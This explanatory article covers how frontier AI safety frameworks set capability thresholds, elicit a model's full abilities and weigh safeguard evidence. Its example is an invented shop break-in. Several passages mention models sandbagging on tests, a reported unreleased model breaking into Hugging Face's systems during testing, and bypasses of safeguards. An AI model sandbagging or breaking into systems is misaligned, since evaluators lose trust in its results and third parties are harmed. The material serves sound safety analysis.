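# Worst-case capability testing and safeguard evidence in frontier AI safety frameworks

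## What are capability thresholds, elicitation and safeguards?

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company that builds highly capable general-purpose AI models states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what protections it will put in place if it finds them. Companies write these frameworks with rare and very large harms in mind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It concentrates on three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research itself.

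### The if-then rule

Each framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have specific safeguards in place before deploying it. At the highest levels, this requirement starts during development.

OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model reaches High when its abilities significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical when they open an unprecedented route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, a model that automates a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target is High. A model that finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help is Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not it plans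 a release, and the 2025 text commits it to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. In September 2026 the company placed a model at Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model, Astra, meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold "with the right tools and access".

Other developers use different names for much the same thresholds. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls them Critical Capability Levels. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains that the laboratory's researchers trace the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then look for the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to that harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, borrowed the idea of graded levels from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. In the launch post for its first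 framework, Anthropic (2023) put a program that only plays chess at level 1. It put the chatbots of the time at level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. Level 3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low-level ability to act on their own.

A conditional of this kind lets a company put off expensive protections until a model needs them, but it relies on the test in the "if" half. If the company tests too late or not thoroughly enough, the model will cross the threshold before the protections are ready. Anthropic's first framework (2023) added a margin to avoid testing too late. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computation a model would have taken to train without improvements in method). It aimed to set its tests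 to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of concern. Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" for the same purpose.

The "then" half is often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their scheme, a sound framework pairs a measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard for the protections, and commits the company to pause if it cannot meet the standard. The highest overall score was 34% and the median was 18%. The frameworks often qualified the most significant actions, including pauses, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". The scores measure the quality of the documents, not what the companies do in practice,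 so a company with a low score may still be working carefully, though an outsider could not tell.

### The first frameworks

Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, with first suggesting such policies, and describes itself as the first major AI company to publish one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe.

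OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December 2023. It graded the model from low to critical in each area of risk, both with and without protective measures. Only a model that scored "medium" or below with those measures in place could be released to users. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of their own. According to the UK government press release, they also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute later put the number of signatories at 20. The commitments were voluntary, but laws have since begun to rely on these frameworks. As Stelling and colleagues describe, companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code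 of practice that requires a framework, while California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it.

All of these texts have changed over time. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy up to May 2026, including a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. An update in April 2026 clarified that the company remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it. OpenAI issued the second version of its framework in April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it again. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and president have since proposed a common standard under which every company would show that its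 safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to pass a set limit. They did not specify who would enforce it.

### Finding out what a model can do

The remaining terms are easiest to follow with one model and one task. Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to know whether it can break into the web server of a small online shop. The testers build a dummy shop for the purpose. (The model, the shop and the figures are invented.)

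A tester first asks plainly, in an ordinary chat window, and the model declines. She rewords the request as a classroom exercise and gets a page of general advice with no practical use. If she stopped there and reported that the model cannot do the task, she would have little evidence for that conclusion, because she has measured only the model's willingness to help and its performance under restricted conditions, and both can change.

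Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. The first obstacle is refusal, because developers train models to turn down harmful requests. Anthropic warned in its 2023 policy that this training can produce a false negative, where the model declines a task it is able to do. Testers therefore use a low-refusal variant, which is trained or adjusted so that it hardly ever declines. Given the same request about the dummy shop, this variant starts work at once.

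It still works badly, since all it can do is write text. So the testers add a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Here the scaffold consists of a command line on which the model can run programs, a file in which it can keep notes, and a script that starts it afresh when it gets stuck. OpenAI's beta framework illustrates the difference with something more homely, freelance work. An imaginary model cannot find and complete paid jobs on the Fiverr website by itself, but completes some share of them "with some scaffolding and assistance". (OpenAI left the share as a placeholder; it was a sketch of how a result might look, not a measurement.)

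Repeated attempts can make an attacker much more likely to succeed. Suppose the model with its scaffold gets into the shop in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That is the relevant figure for an attacker who can check whether he is in and loses nothing by failing. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that misunderstands a system once may well misunderstand it the same way again, and this makes the gain from repeated attempts smaller.

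The last step is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples of the task, which costs little compared with the original training. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a level 3 model accounted for this by including models that could reach the dangerous ability with extra work costing less than 1% of their original training cost. In the example, fine-tuning on a few hundred worked examples of break-ins raises the success rate per attempt from 5% to 30%.

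Each of these arrangements is a configuration, which is one way of running the model with a particular prompt, set of tools, scaffold, fine-tuning and computation budget. The plain chat window is one configuration, and the fine-tuned low-refusal variant with a command line and twenty tries is another. The answer to "Can the model break into the shop?" depends on which configurations count, and several frameworks direct evaluators towards the strongest ones they can build.

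Evaluators may measure less ability than someone else could get from the same model. This difference is called the elicitation gap. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. The company judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's ability to be low.

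To judge how dangerous a model is, evaluators need to know its uplift, the increase in an actor's chance of causing harm that is due to the model, compared with the other tools at hand. A successful break-in at a shop doesn't establish uplift, because if the owner never changed the factory password, anyone with a search engine could have got in. If amateurs succeed 10% of the time with a search engine and 12% with the model, the uplift is two percentage points. If they succeed 60% of the time with the model, it is 50 points. Experimenters can measure uplift by giving one group access to the model and withholding it from a comparable group, a design that Anthropic's 2023 policy mentions.

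The baseline a model is compared with makes a large difference. Anthropic used search engines and textbooks and excluded other companies' language models, reasoning that one company's dangerous product does not excuse another's. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the model with the tools available in 2021.

### Keeping people from using it

If tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, the company can still release it with adequate safeguards, which are measures that stop a capable model from being used for severe harm. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 described four layers of safeguards. Access controls fit the protections to the customer, so a vetted security firm might get help breaking into computer systems that an anonymous account would not. Classifiers, which are separate models that read requests and answers in real time, block the dangerous ones.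 Slower monitoring examines conversations afterwards in more depth. In one version, a small, cheap model would scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. The fourth layer is a procedure for detecting and repairing failures of the other three. All four layers supplement the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests.

Each layer can fail. A bypass is any successful way round a safeguard. For example, a user might get help entering a shop by claiming that he owns it and has locked himself out. This claim would probably work only for similar requests. A universal bypass works across most harmful requests, and it is much more serious because one person can discover it and many others can copy it.

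OpenAI's 2025 framework describes three claims a company might make about its safeguards against malicious users: that these users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that some can but monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access would not try to get such help. Each claim needs different evidence. Experts can test the first by attacking the model at length. The second depends on how quickly the company notices and responds to misuse, and the third mostly on checking who the customers are.

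Once the model is public, production traffic (the requests that real users send to a deployed model) provides another source of information. In the example, these requests would come from students with security homework, shop owners asking why the payment page has stopped working, professionals checking their own servers, and perhaps a person who wants to rob a shop.

### Two questions

Frontier AI safety frameworks distinguish, under various names, between what a model could do in the hands of someone trying hard and what people can do with it as deployed. Anthropic made this distinction from the start, in a note to its 2023 policy. The capability threshold concerned whether the model had "the internal knowledge" to enable harm, whereas expert attacks on the finished product would test whether it could cause harm "under realistic circumstances", with refusals and misuse detection switched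 on. In its beta framework, OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on the model with and without its protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two separate documents that the company prepares, a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections are good enough. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both, assesses the residual risk (what remains after accounting for safeguards), and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

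The two questions need different evidence. To answer the first, evaluators build strong configurations of the model, including low-refusal variants, and record what they achieve. To answer the second, testers attack the safeguards on the version that users will get, and measurements of production traffic add evidence after release. A month of traffic without a break-in does not show that the model can't break into the shop, because perhaps nobody capable has tried. Likewise, if a low-refusal variant breaks in every time, that does not establish whether any customer could make the public version do the same.

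## What do the frameworks require evaluators to try?

Evaluators can always give a model one more tool or another day of computation, so a framework needs a rule for when they have tried hard enough. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published one, although Anthropic has since dropped most of its rule. The European Union's code of practice contains another for the companies that sign it. Most of these rules require evaluators to match the effort of a particular kind of person, usually an attacker, but don't fully specify who that attacker is or what resources he has.

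### OpenAI: the adversary in the threat model

Of the three companies, OpenAI has the most specific clause now in force. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework aims for tests that come close to "the full capability" that the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could get out of a model OpenAI may deploy. (A threat model is a company's account of who might cause a particular harm and how.) Evaluators run the model at its highest-capability settings and connect it to the "best presently-available scaffolds". They also use a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the tests, which may mean building a separate low-refusal variant. In the online shop example, these requirements rule out testing the model only through the plain chat window.

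The clause calls for fine-tuning only when it fits the access that OpenAI expects attackers to have, and its example is a model whose weights OpenAI will release. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can train the model further.) Someone who can only send requests to OpenAI's servers cannot retrain the model, so a result from a retrained version would overstate what they could do. This reasoning fails if the weights are stolen, because the thief could fine-tune the model as freely as if OpenAI had published them. The clause does not call for a test of that case. OpenAI instead addresses theft through security controls, which it requires for High models while they are still in development. The 2023 beta edition had no such condition. At that time, OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no protections in place.

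The relevant adversary depends on the threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, the High threshold covers help to a "novice" with a basic technical background, while one form of the Critical threshold covers help to an expert. Requiring the best available scaffolds is sensible even when testing for High, since a novice can download what an expert has built. This answers most of the argument that a simple scaffold is enough because a novice would never build an elaborate one. Even so, OpenAI describes its aim as approximating "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", which excludes an attacker who finds a method that nobody expected.

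OpenAI allows for such surprises by treating any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use and misuse, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. Suppose the testers' model gets into the dummy shop in 30% of attempts. A better scaffold might raise that to 50% a year later, so a score below the threshold does not show that the model's ability is below it. OpenAI promises to take this uncertainty into account, follow new techniques and reassess its tests as needed. It gives no figure for how far below a threshold a model must score before the company may treat it as below that threshold.

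OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every covered model. These tests use proxies, which are tasks that are easier to measure than the real danger but should track it. Before testing, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether to order a "deep dive", which takes more resources and can include attacks by human experts, biology lab studies and assessments by outside groups. If no automated score crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend nothing further.

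OpenAI says it emphasizes automated tests because it now releases models more frequently, and it uses deep dives to check periodically that those tests are still valid. That seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on where the company sets the indicative thresholds. A low score on a proxy task gives only a lower bound on the model's ability at that task, which is itself a stand-in for the capability of concern. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" to draw a conclusion about the model from such scores.

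This effort could still fail if a model holds back on purpose. OpenAI uses the term sandbagging for a model's ability and tendency to respond to tests in a way that differs significantly from its behaviour under real conditions. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators can either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored had it tried. OpenAI does not explain how evaluators would estimate that bound, which is hard for a model whose real performance they have never seen.

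### What OpenAI has changed since

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, without withdrawing its Preparedness Framework. The new document serves as OpenAI's published framework under Californian law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It keeps the sentence about lower bounds almost word for word but replaces the list of techniques with a reference to "state-of-the-art evaluations". In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach and the new document as an application of the relevant parts to specific legal duties, so the testers' instructions have presumably stayed the same.

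The omission may matter for enforcement, however. California's fines apply to violations of the framework that a developer publishes under the law. The framework OpenAI publishes for that purpose does not require evaluators to use a low-refusal variant, a scaffold or fine-tuning. But OpenAI states that the two documents together describe its practices, and a regulator might read them together.

The newer document adds that some of OpenAI's tests can help to rule a threshold out, but that a model can pass them without having reached it. Together with the rule on lower bounds, this means that a low score may understate the danger and a high one may overstate it. OpenAI also says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. This arguably protects against the elicitation gap better than a list of techniques would,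 because failing to find an ability is no longer automatically treated as evidence that the model lacks it.

OpenAI does not apply this approach to harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, and sets no levels for evaluators to test against. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, though it calls this view exploratory.

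OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its tighter safeguards to preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company underestimated what the model could do.

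The Hugging Face incident shows a limit of the 2025 clause, which applies to the "deployment candidate model". OpenAI tests earlier versions only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecasts underestimate that risk, OpenAI does not run the tests that would correct them.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before it did so. When OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September 2026, it linked to the April 2025 edition. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its next broad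 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), covers protections from research through to deployment. OpenAI appears not to have issued a third edition by then, which leaves the 2025 wording in force.

### Google: appropriate effort and a margin

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of a document that Google DeepMind first published in 2024, has a looser clause. Under it, the company's evaluators "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. What is appropriate depends on the threats Google has identified, and the purpose is to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model".

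Google's evaluators have to consider what people will probably build, whereas OpenAI's have to consider what an adversary could extract. These often coincide, since a criminal's hacking tool is also a system that somebody is likely to build. They differ when an attack is possible but improbable, and frameworks of this kind exist largely to guard against improbable events.

Google's clause also mentions neither refusals nor fine-tuning. However, Google defines this stage as an assessment of what the model could contribute to harm "without appropriate mitigations", and it lists safety fine-tuning among the mitigations. That definition seems to require testing a low-refusal variant, or something like it, rather than only the ordinary public version, though Google does not say so explicitly.

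Google is more candid than OpenAI about the weakness of its own tests. It acknowledges that outsiders may put "significantly more" effort into bringing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk. OpenAI responds to this problem mainly by trying harder in its tests, while Google designs its evaluations and sets its alert thresholds conservatively. Each Critical Capability Level has an "alert threshold", meant to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the level itself leaves room for error if testers have missed some ability.

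The framework doesn't specify how large the margin is. Google may also move the alert threshold in either direction. It can adjust the threshold if progress is so fast that the buffer no longer looks adequate. It may also update the threshold if a model sets off the alert but Google judges that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level and that its risks are acceptable. Allowing these changes is reasonable, since a badly placed threshold is of little use. But the judgment that a model is still far away depends on the same elicitation whose shortcomings the margin is supposed to cover.

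Google makes an exception for models that speed up AI research. As a frontier developer, it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into such research than it does, so it may look at how much its own work has accelerated, in addition to running tests. This argument has some merit, because thousands of engineers using a model every day for work they care about will probably learn more about how useful it is than a small team with a fixed set of tasks.

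The exception has two weaknesses. Google's researchers may take months to reorganise their work around a new model, so their progress could lag behind what the model can do. Another large developer might also find a better way to use the model. Neither weakness seems to invalidate the evidence, since Google uses it alongside tests. In biology and cyberattacks, however, Google has no such reassurance and must assume that somebody may try harder than its evaluators did.

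### How often the rules apply

The timing of tests matters because elicitation improves after a model's release. Google carries out a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks for meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, using factors such as the model's size, origins and general benchmark scores. Google repeats the full assessment if it believes the increase could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risks. It may omit a full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible body within Google accepts the remaining risk.

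OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. The framework can apply again to an old model if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it or releases its weights. OpenAI usually requires no extra safety measures for a model derived from one it already found to be below High, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

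Neither company sets a date for retesting a model that has not changed, although someone may write a much better scaffold for it after the first tests. OpenAI comes closest, promising in its newer document to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one. Whether a better scaffold would prompt an update therefore depends largely on whether OpenAI counts an ability that the scaffold brings out as a change in the model.

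### Anthropic: from a budget to an attacker

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, in addition to the tests tied to growth in effective compute. It also allowed for extra work costing up to 1% of a model's training, which served as something like a budget for elicitation. For a hypothetical model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would be $1 million, which is far more than most amateurs have but within reach of an organised group.

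A rule like this is easy to understand, and an auditor with access to the accounts could check it. But it ties the hypothetical attacker's budget to the model's training cost. If the next model costs ten times as much to train, the budget also grows tenfold, even though real attackers have no more money than before.

The 2023 policy combined this budget with its sixfold buffer. Suppose the tests trigger at an effective compute of C, so the dangerous level is 6C. A model just short of C passes, and the next test is due after a fourfold increase, at just under 4C. That is still below the dangerous level by a factor of about 1.5, which leaves some margin for abilities that the testers failed to bring out.

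In its October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. It relied instead on rough predictions and its observations. It considered the risk minimal while abilities rose fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions in future.

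The testing schedule also caused problems. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and explained that the delay had let its teams refine their elicitation. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months to avoid "rushed elicitation". Frequent tests catch new techniques sooner, but they leave evaluators less time to build the strong configurations that make a negative result informative.

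Version 2.0, which took effect the same month, replaced the fixed budget with a description of an attacker. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, evaluators had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model even with the resources of a realistic attacker. They had to test a model without safety training, which might hide an ability, because Anthropic assumed that attackers might get around that training or steal the weights. They also had to do at least basic fine-tuning so that the model would follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

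Anthropic's policy went further than OpenAI's in accounting for theft of model weights. It required evaluators to do at least "basic" fine-tuning on any model that went through a full assessment, whatever the company's plans for the weights. A well-funded group with stolen weights could do much more, and the policy covered this only through its general requirement to consider what a realistic attacker would have.

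That requirement could also become more demanding without any change in its wording. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Such programmes can employ specialists and rent computers for months, so evaluators had to do far more to rule out help to them than to rule out help to a lone amateur.

Anthropic removed the criterion when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Since version 3.0, the policy has been organised around published safety goals and Risk Reports, in which Anthropic quantifies the risk across all its deployed models. The body of version 3.1, from April 2026, contains no criterion for elicitation and commits the company only to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. Two more versions followed by the end of May. Anthropic's summaries of these do not mention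 elicitation, but they do mention a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board, can now request outside review of Risk Reports.

Anthropic now promises less in its policy, which no longer explicitly requires testers to use a low-refusal variant of the model or to do any fine-tuning. Testers may still do both, and the evidence on that is in the reports that accompany each model. It is risky to infer practice from the policy's text, because Anthropic's evaluators omitted basic techniques in 2024 under a policy that had explicit numbers in it.

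A change in the company's position had also made the criterion less central. Careful elicitation matters most when a developer wants to conclude that a model is below a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still judged that Claude Opus 4.6, a new model at the time, had not crossed the threshold. To avoid relying on that judgment alone, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developer's work. A company that expects to argue less often that its models lack an ability has less use for a detailed standard for showing it. This is an inference from the order of events, and the company may have had other motives.

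### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains much of what Anthropic removed. Under Appendix 3.2 of its Safety and Security chapter, signatories agree to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. These are meant to minimise the risk that evaluators fail to bring out the model's full capabilities, or that the model deceives them during tests, for example by sandbagging. The appendix's examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, better scaffolds and tools, and more computation when the model answers.

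Signatories must at least match the realistic abilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario. They must also match the context in which people are expected to use the model, for instance by giving it equivalent tools. The appendix thus combines OpenAI's concern with the adversary and Google's concern with the systems that people are likely to build. Having both is useful because some of the risks in the code involve no attacker. For example, to test whether a model will escape its developer's control during ordinary work, evaluators can reproduce the model's expected use.

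The code is also firmer than the companies' own texts. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory that tests carelessly breaks a commitment it made to a regulator, which is more serious than falling short of an aim in its own document. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, so the appendix binds them even if their own frameworks leave out the techniques, as OpenAI's newer one does. The standards "state of the art" and "realistic" rise as techniques improve, without anyone having to amend the code, but a company and a regulator may disagree about what attackers can do at a given time.

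In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks on criteria that included whether a company's elicitation matches the efforts of threat actors. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions that were current then, so the scores no longer describe the frameworks those two companies use. Anthropic's current policy would probably score lower on this criterion than version 2.2, because it no longer describes an attacker for evaluators to match.

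| Framework | Techniques named | Whose effort evaluators must match | How binding the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Highest-capability settings, low-refusal variant, best available scaffolds; fine-tuning if the company will release the weights | The adversary in the threat model, at the high end of expected effort | A stated aim: evaluations "are intended to approximate" |
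| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | None; "state-of-the-art evaluations" | Nobody named | A description of practice: "we accordingly treat" results as a lower bound |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Scaffolding, inference compute, "other augmentations" | Those likely to build systems with the model; for AI research, Google may also use its own progress as evidence | Weak: "seek to apply appropriate" techniques |
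| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023, replaced) | Extra work on the trained model | Nobody named; a budget of 1% of training cost | Firm, with a number |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024 to 2025, replaced) | Testing without safety training, basic fine-tuning; scaffolds and expert prompting where an attacker would have them | Realistic attackers | Firm on the minimum, open to judgment above it |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 (April 2026) | None in the body | Nobody named | General: "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |
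| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.2 (July 2025) | Computation at the time of answering, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering, as examples | Realistic misuse actors, and the expected context of use | Firm for companies that sign: "will" |

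## Why does testing at full effort amount to taking a maximum?

Evaluators who test a model in several configurations get several scores, but they must reach one conclusion about whether the model has crossed a threshold. The frameworks give much more detail on how to get the scores than on how to combine them. In practice, a company that acts on the strongest result its evaluators can get is taking the highest score and ignoring the others, though no framework describes the rule in those terms.

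### Two ways to combine scores

Let s(c) be the model's score in configuration c, and let w(c) be that configuration's share of all use, so that the shares add up to 1. Usage-weighted aggregation is the average Σ w(c)s(c), in which each score counts in proportion to how often people run the model that way. Worst-case aggregation is max s(c), the largest of the scores. ("Worst" means most dangerous here, so the worst case is the model's best performance.)

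The table describes an invented model with four configurations. The score is the percentage of a set of hacking tasks that the model completes, and the threshold is 50.

| Configuration | Share of use | Score | Contribution to the average | Cost to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 90% | 10 | 9.00 | Almost nothing |
| Chat with web search | 8% | 20 | 1.60 | Almost nothing |
| Agent scaffold | 1.9% | 45 | 0.86 | $2,000 |
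| Fine-tuned agent | 0.1% | 70 | 0.07 | $50,000 |

The usage-weighted average is about 11.5, far below the threshold, while the maximum is 70, well above it. The average also barely changes with the score of the configuration that should worry the company most. If the fine-tuned agent completed every task, its score would rise from 70 to 100, but the average would rise by only 0.03 points. The fine-tuned agent would have to account for about two thirds of all use for the average to reach 50.

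A capability threshold concerns what a model *can* do, so testing against it means finding a maximum rather than an average. A model can do something if at least one way of running it succeeds, and at least one score reaches a threshold of 50 exactly when the highest score does. The average measures how much ability a company's typical customer draws on, which is useful for other purposes. OpenAI openly applied a maximum in one place, though over categories of risk and not over configurations. The 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework set a model's overall risk level at the highest of its levels in the separate categories, which the blogger thezvi noted with approval in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

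Because the result is a maximum, one reproducible success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but a failure in one configuration doesn't rule out success in another. If the evaluators in the example never build the fine-tuned agent, their highest score is 45 and the model passes. All three of their measurements are correct, but the evaluators couldn't tell from them that the fine-tuned agent would score 70.

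This matters because scores differ between configurations. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports 60,112 scored answers from six models, called directly or placed inside scaffolds. One scaffold, which splits a job into parts and delegates them, lowered the rate of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points on average, though it worsened results on two of the tests and improved them on another. A second scaffold made little difference overall. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of model and surrounding software on 328 cases each and concluded that safety depends on how the two work together. Both studies measured how safely models behave, not how much damage they could do at full effort, but they suggest that evaluators can't identify the most dangerous configuration in advance and test only that one.

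Some rules fall between the mean and the maximum. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the average of the worst one, three or five sub-task scores alongside the ordinary mean, which can hide a few severe failures. If the evaluators in the example averaged the top two configurations, they would get 57.5 and the model would be over the threshold. If they averaged the top three, they would get 45 and it would pass. Such a rule is less sensitive than the maximum to one freak result, but someone has to choose how many scores to average, and in this example that choice determines whether the model passes.

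### What the attacker can afford

Evaluators limit the maximum to configurations a realistic attacker could reach. With enough data and computation, a determined group could train almost any large model to do the hacking tasks, so a maximum over every conceivable configuration would reflect that training more than the original model.

If the attacker has a budget B, the relevant figure is M(B), the largest s(c) among configurations that cost no more than B. In the example, an attacker with $10,000 can get 45 out of the model and one with $100,000 can get 70. The same test results therefore put the model below the threshold for the first attacker and above it for the second. M(B) never falls as B rises, so a company that assumes a poorer attacker can make its model look safer but never more dangerous.

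The assumed budget covers infrastructure and information as well as money. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic considered techniques available to "a moderately resourced group". It explained in a footnote that this excluded techniques that need a lot of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic left some headroom in case someone stole the model or modified it through the company's fine-tuning products in the months after testing, but acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

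Stelling and colleagues gave one framework 75% on this point because it ties elicitation effort to the resources of the actors in its threat models. They wanted more detail on what resources it assumed those actors have. In the notation above, the company said that it uses M(B) but didn't specify B, so an outsider cannot check the maximum.

The budget also makes a seemingly pure worst-case rule depend partly on likelihood. Usage weighting counts a configuration in proportion to its share of use, whereas the attacker-bounded maximum counts it fully or not at all, depending on whether evaluators think a realistic attacker could build it. That judgement is at least partly about probability, but evaluators make it once, before testing, and the final score does not show it.

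The budget should also include the number of attempts, because repeated tries raise the chance of success, as they did for the intruder at the online shop. A success rate of 2% per try becomes about 87% over 100 independent tries (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), so one try and a hundred tries are different configurations.

The 87% figure holds only if every target is equally vulnerable. Suppose the model succeeds in 4% of tries against half the targets and never succeeds against the rest. The average is still 2% per try, but after 100 tries at each target the attacker has got into only about 49% of them. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) find this kind of variation between requests when people try to get round safeguards, and find that single-try tests understate the risk. To estimate success over 100 tries, evaluators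 need to run each task many times and look at how the success rate varies between tasks.

### The averages that remain

So far s(c) has been treated as a single number, but it is an average over tasks. Evaluators take the maximum of this average over configurations, which can mislead them in either direction.

Taking the maximum of the configurations' average scores understates the danger if an attacker can switch configurations between tasks. Suppose one configuration scores 80 at finding flaws in software and 10 at exploiting them, and another scores 10 at finding them and 80 at exploiting them. Each averages 45, so the maximum is 45 and the model passes. An attacker who uses the first to find a flaw and the second to exploit it effectively scores 80 on both tasks.

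An average score overstates the danger if harm requires every step of a long chain. A model that succeeds at each of five steps 70% of the time will complete all five in about 17% of attempts (0.7⁵), assuming the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each. If the 70% is instead an average across steps, and there is one step the model can never do, the model cannot complete the chain without help.

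The choice of tasks sets the weights in this average. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that combining different kinds of error into one score for refusal tests fixes how much each kind matters and assumes a proportion of dangerous requests. It also cites experiments in which irrelevant context improved some answers and worsened others, so the mean barely changed even though the worst-affected questions became much worse. A company that takes the maximum of this average over configurations can likewise miss a dangerous tail of tasks.

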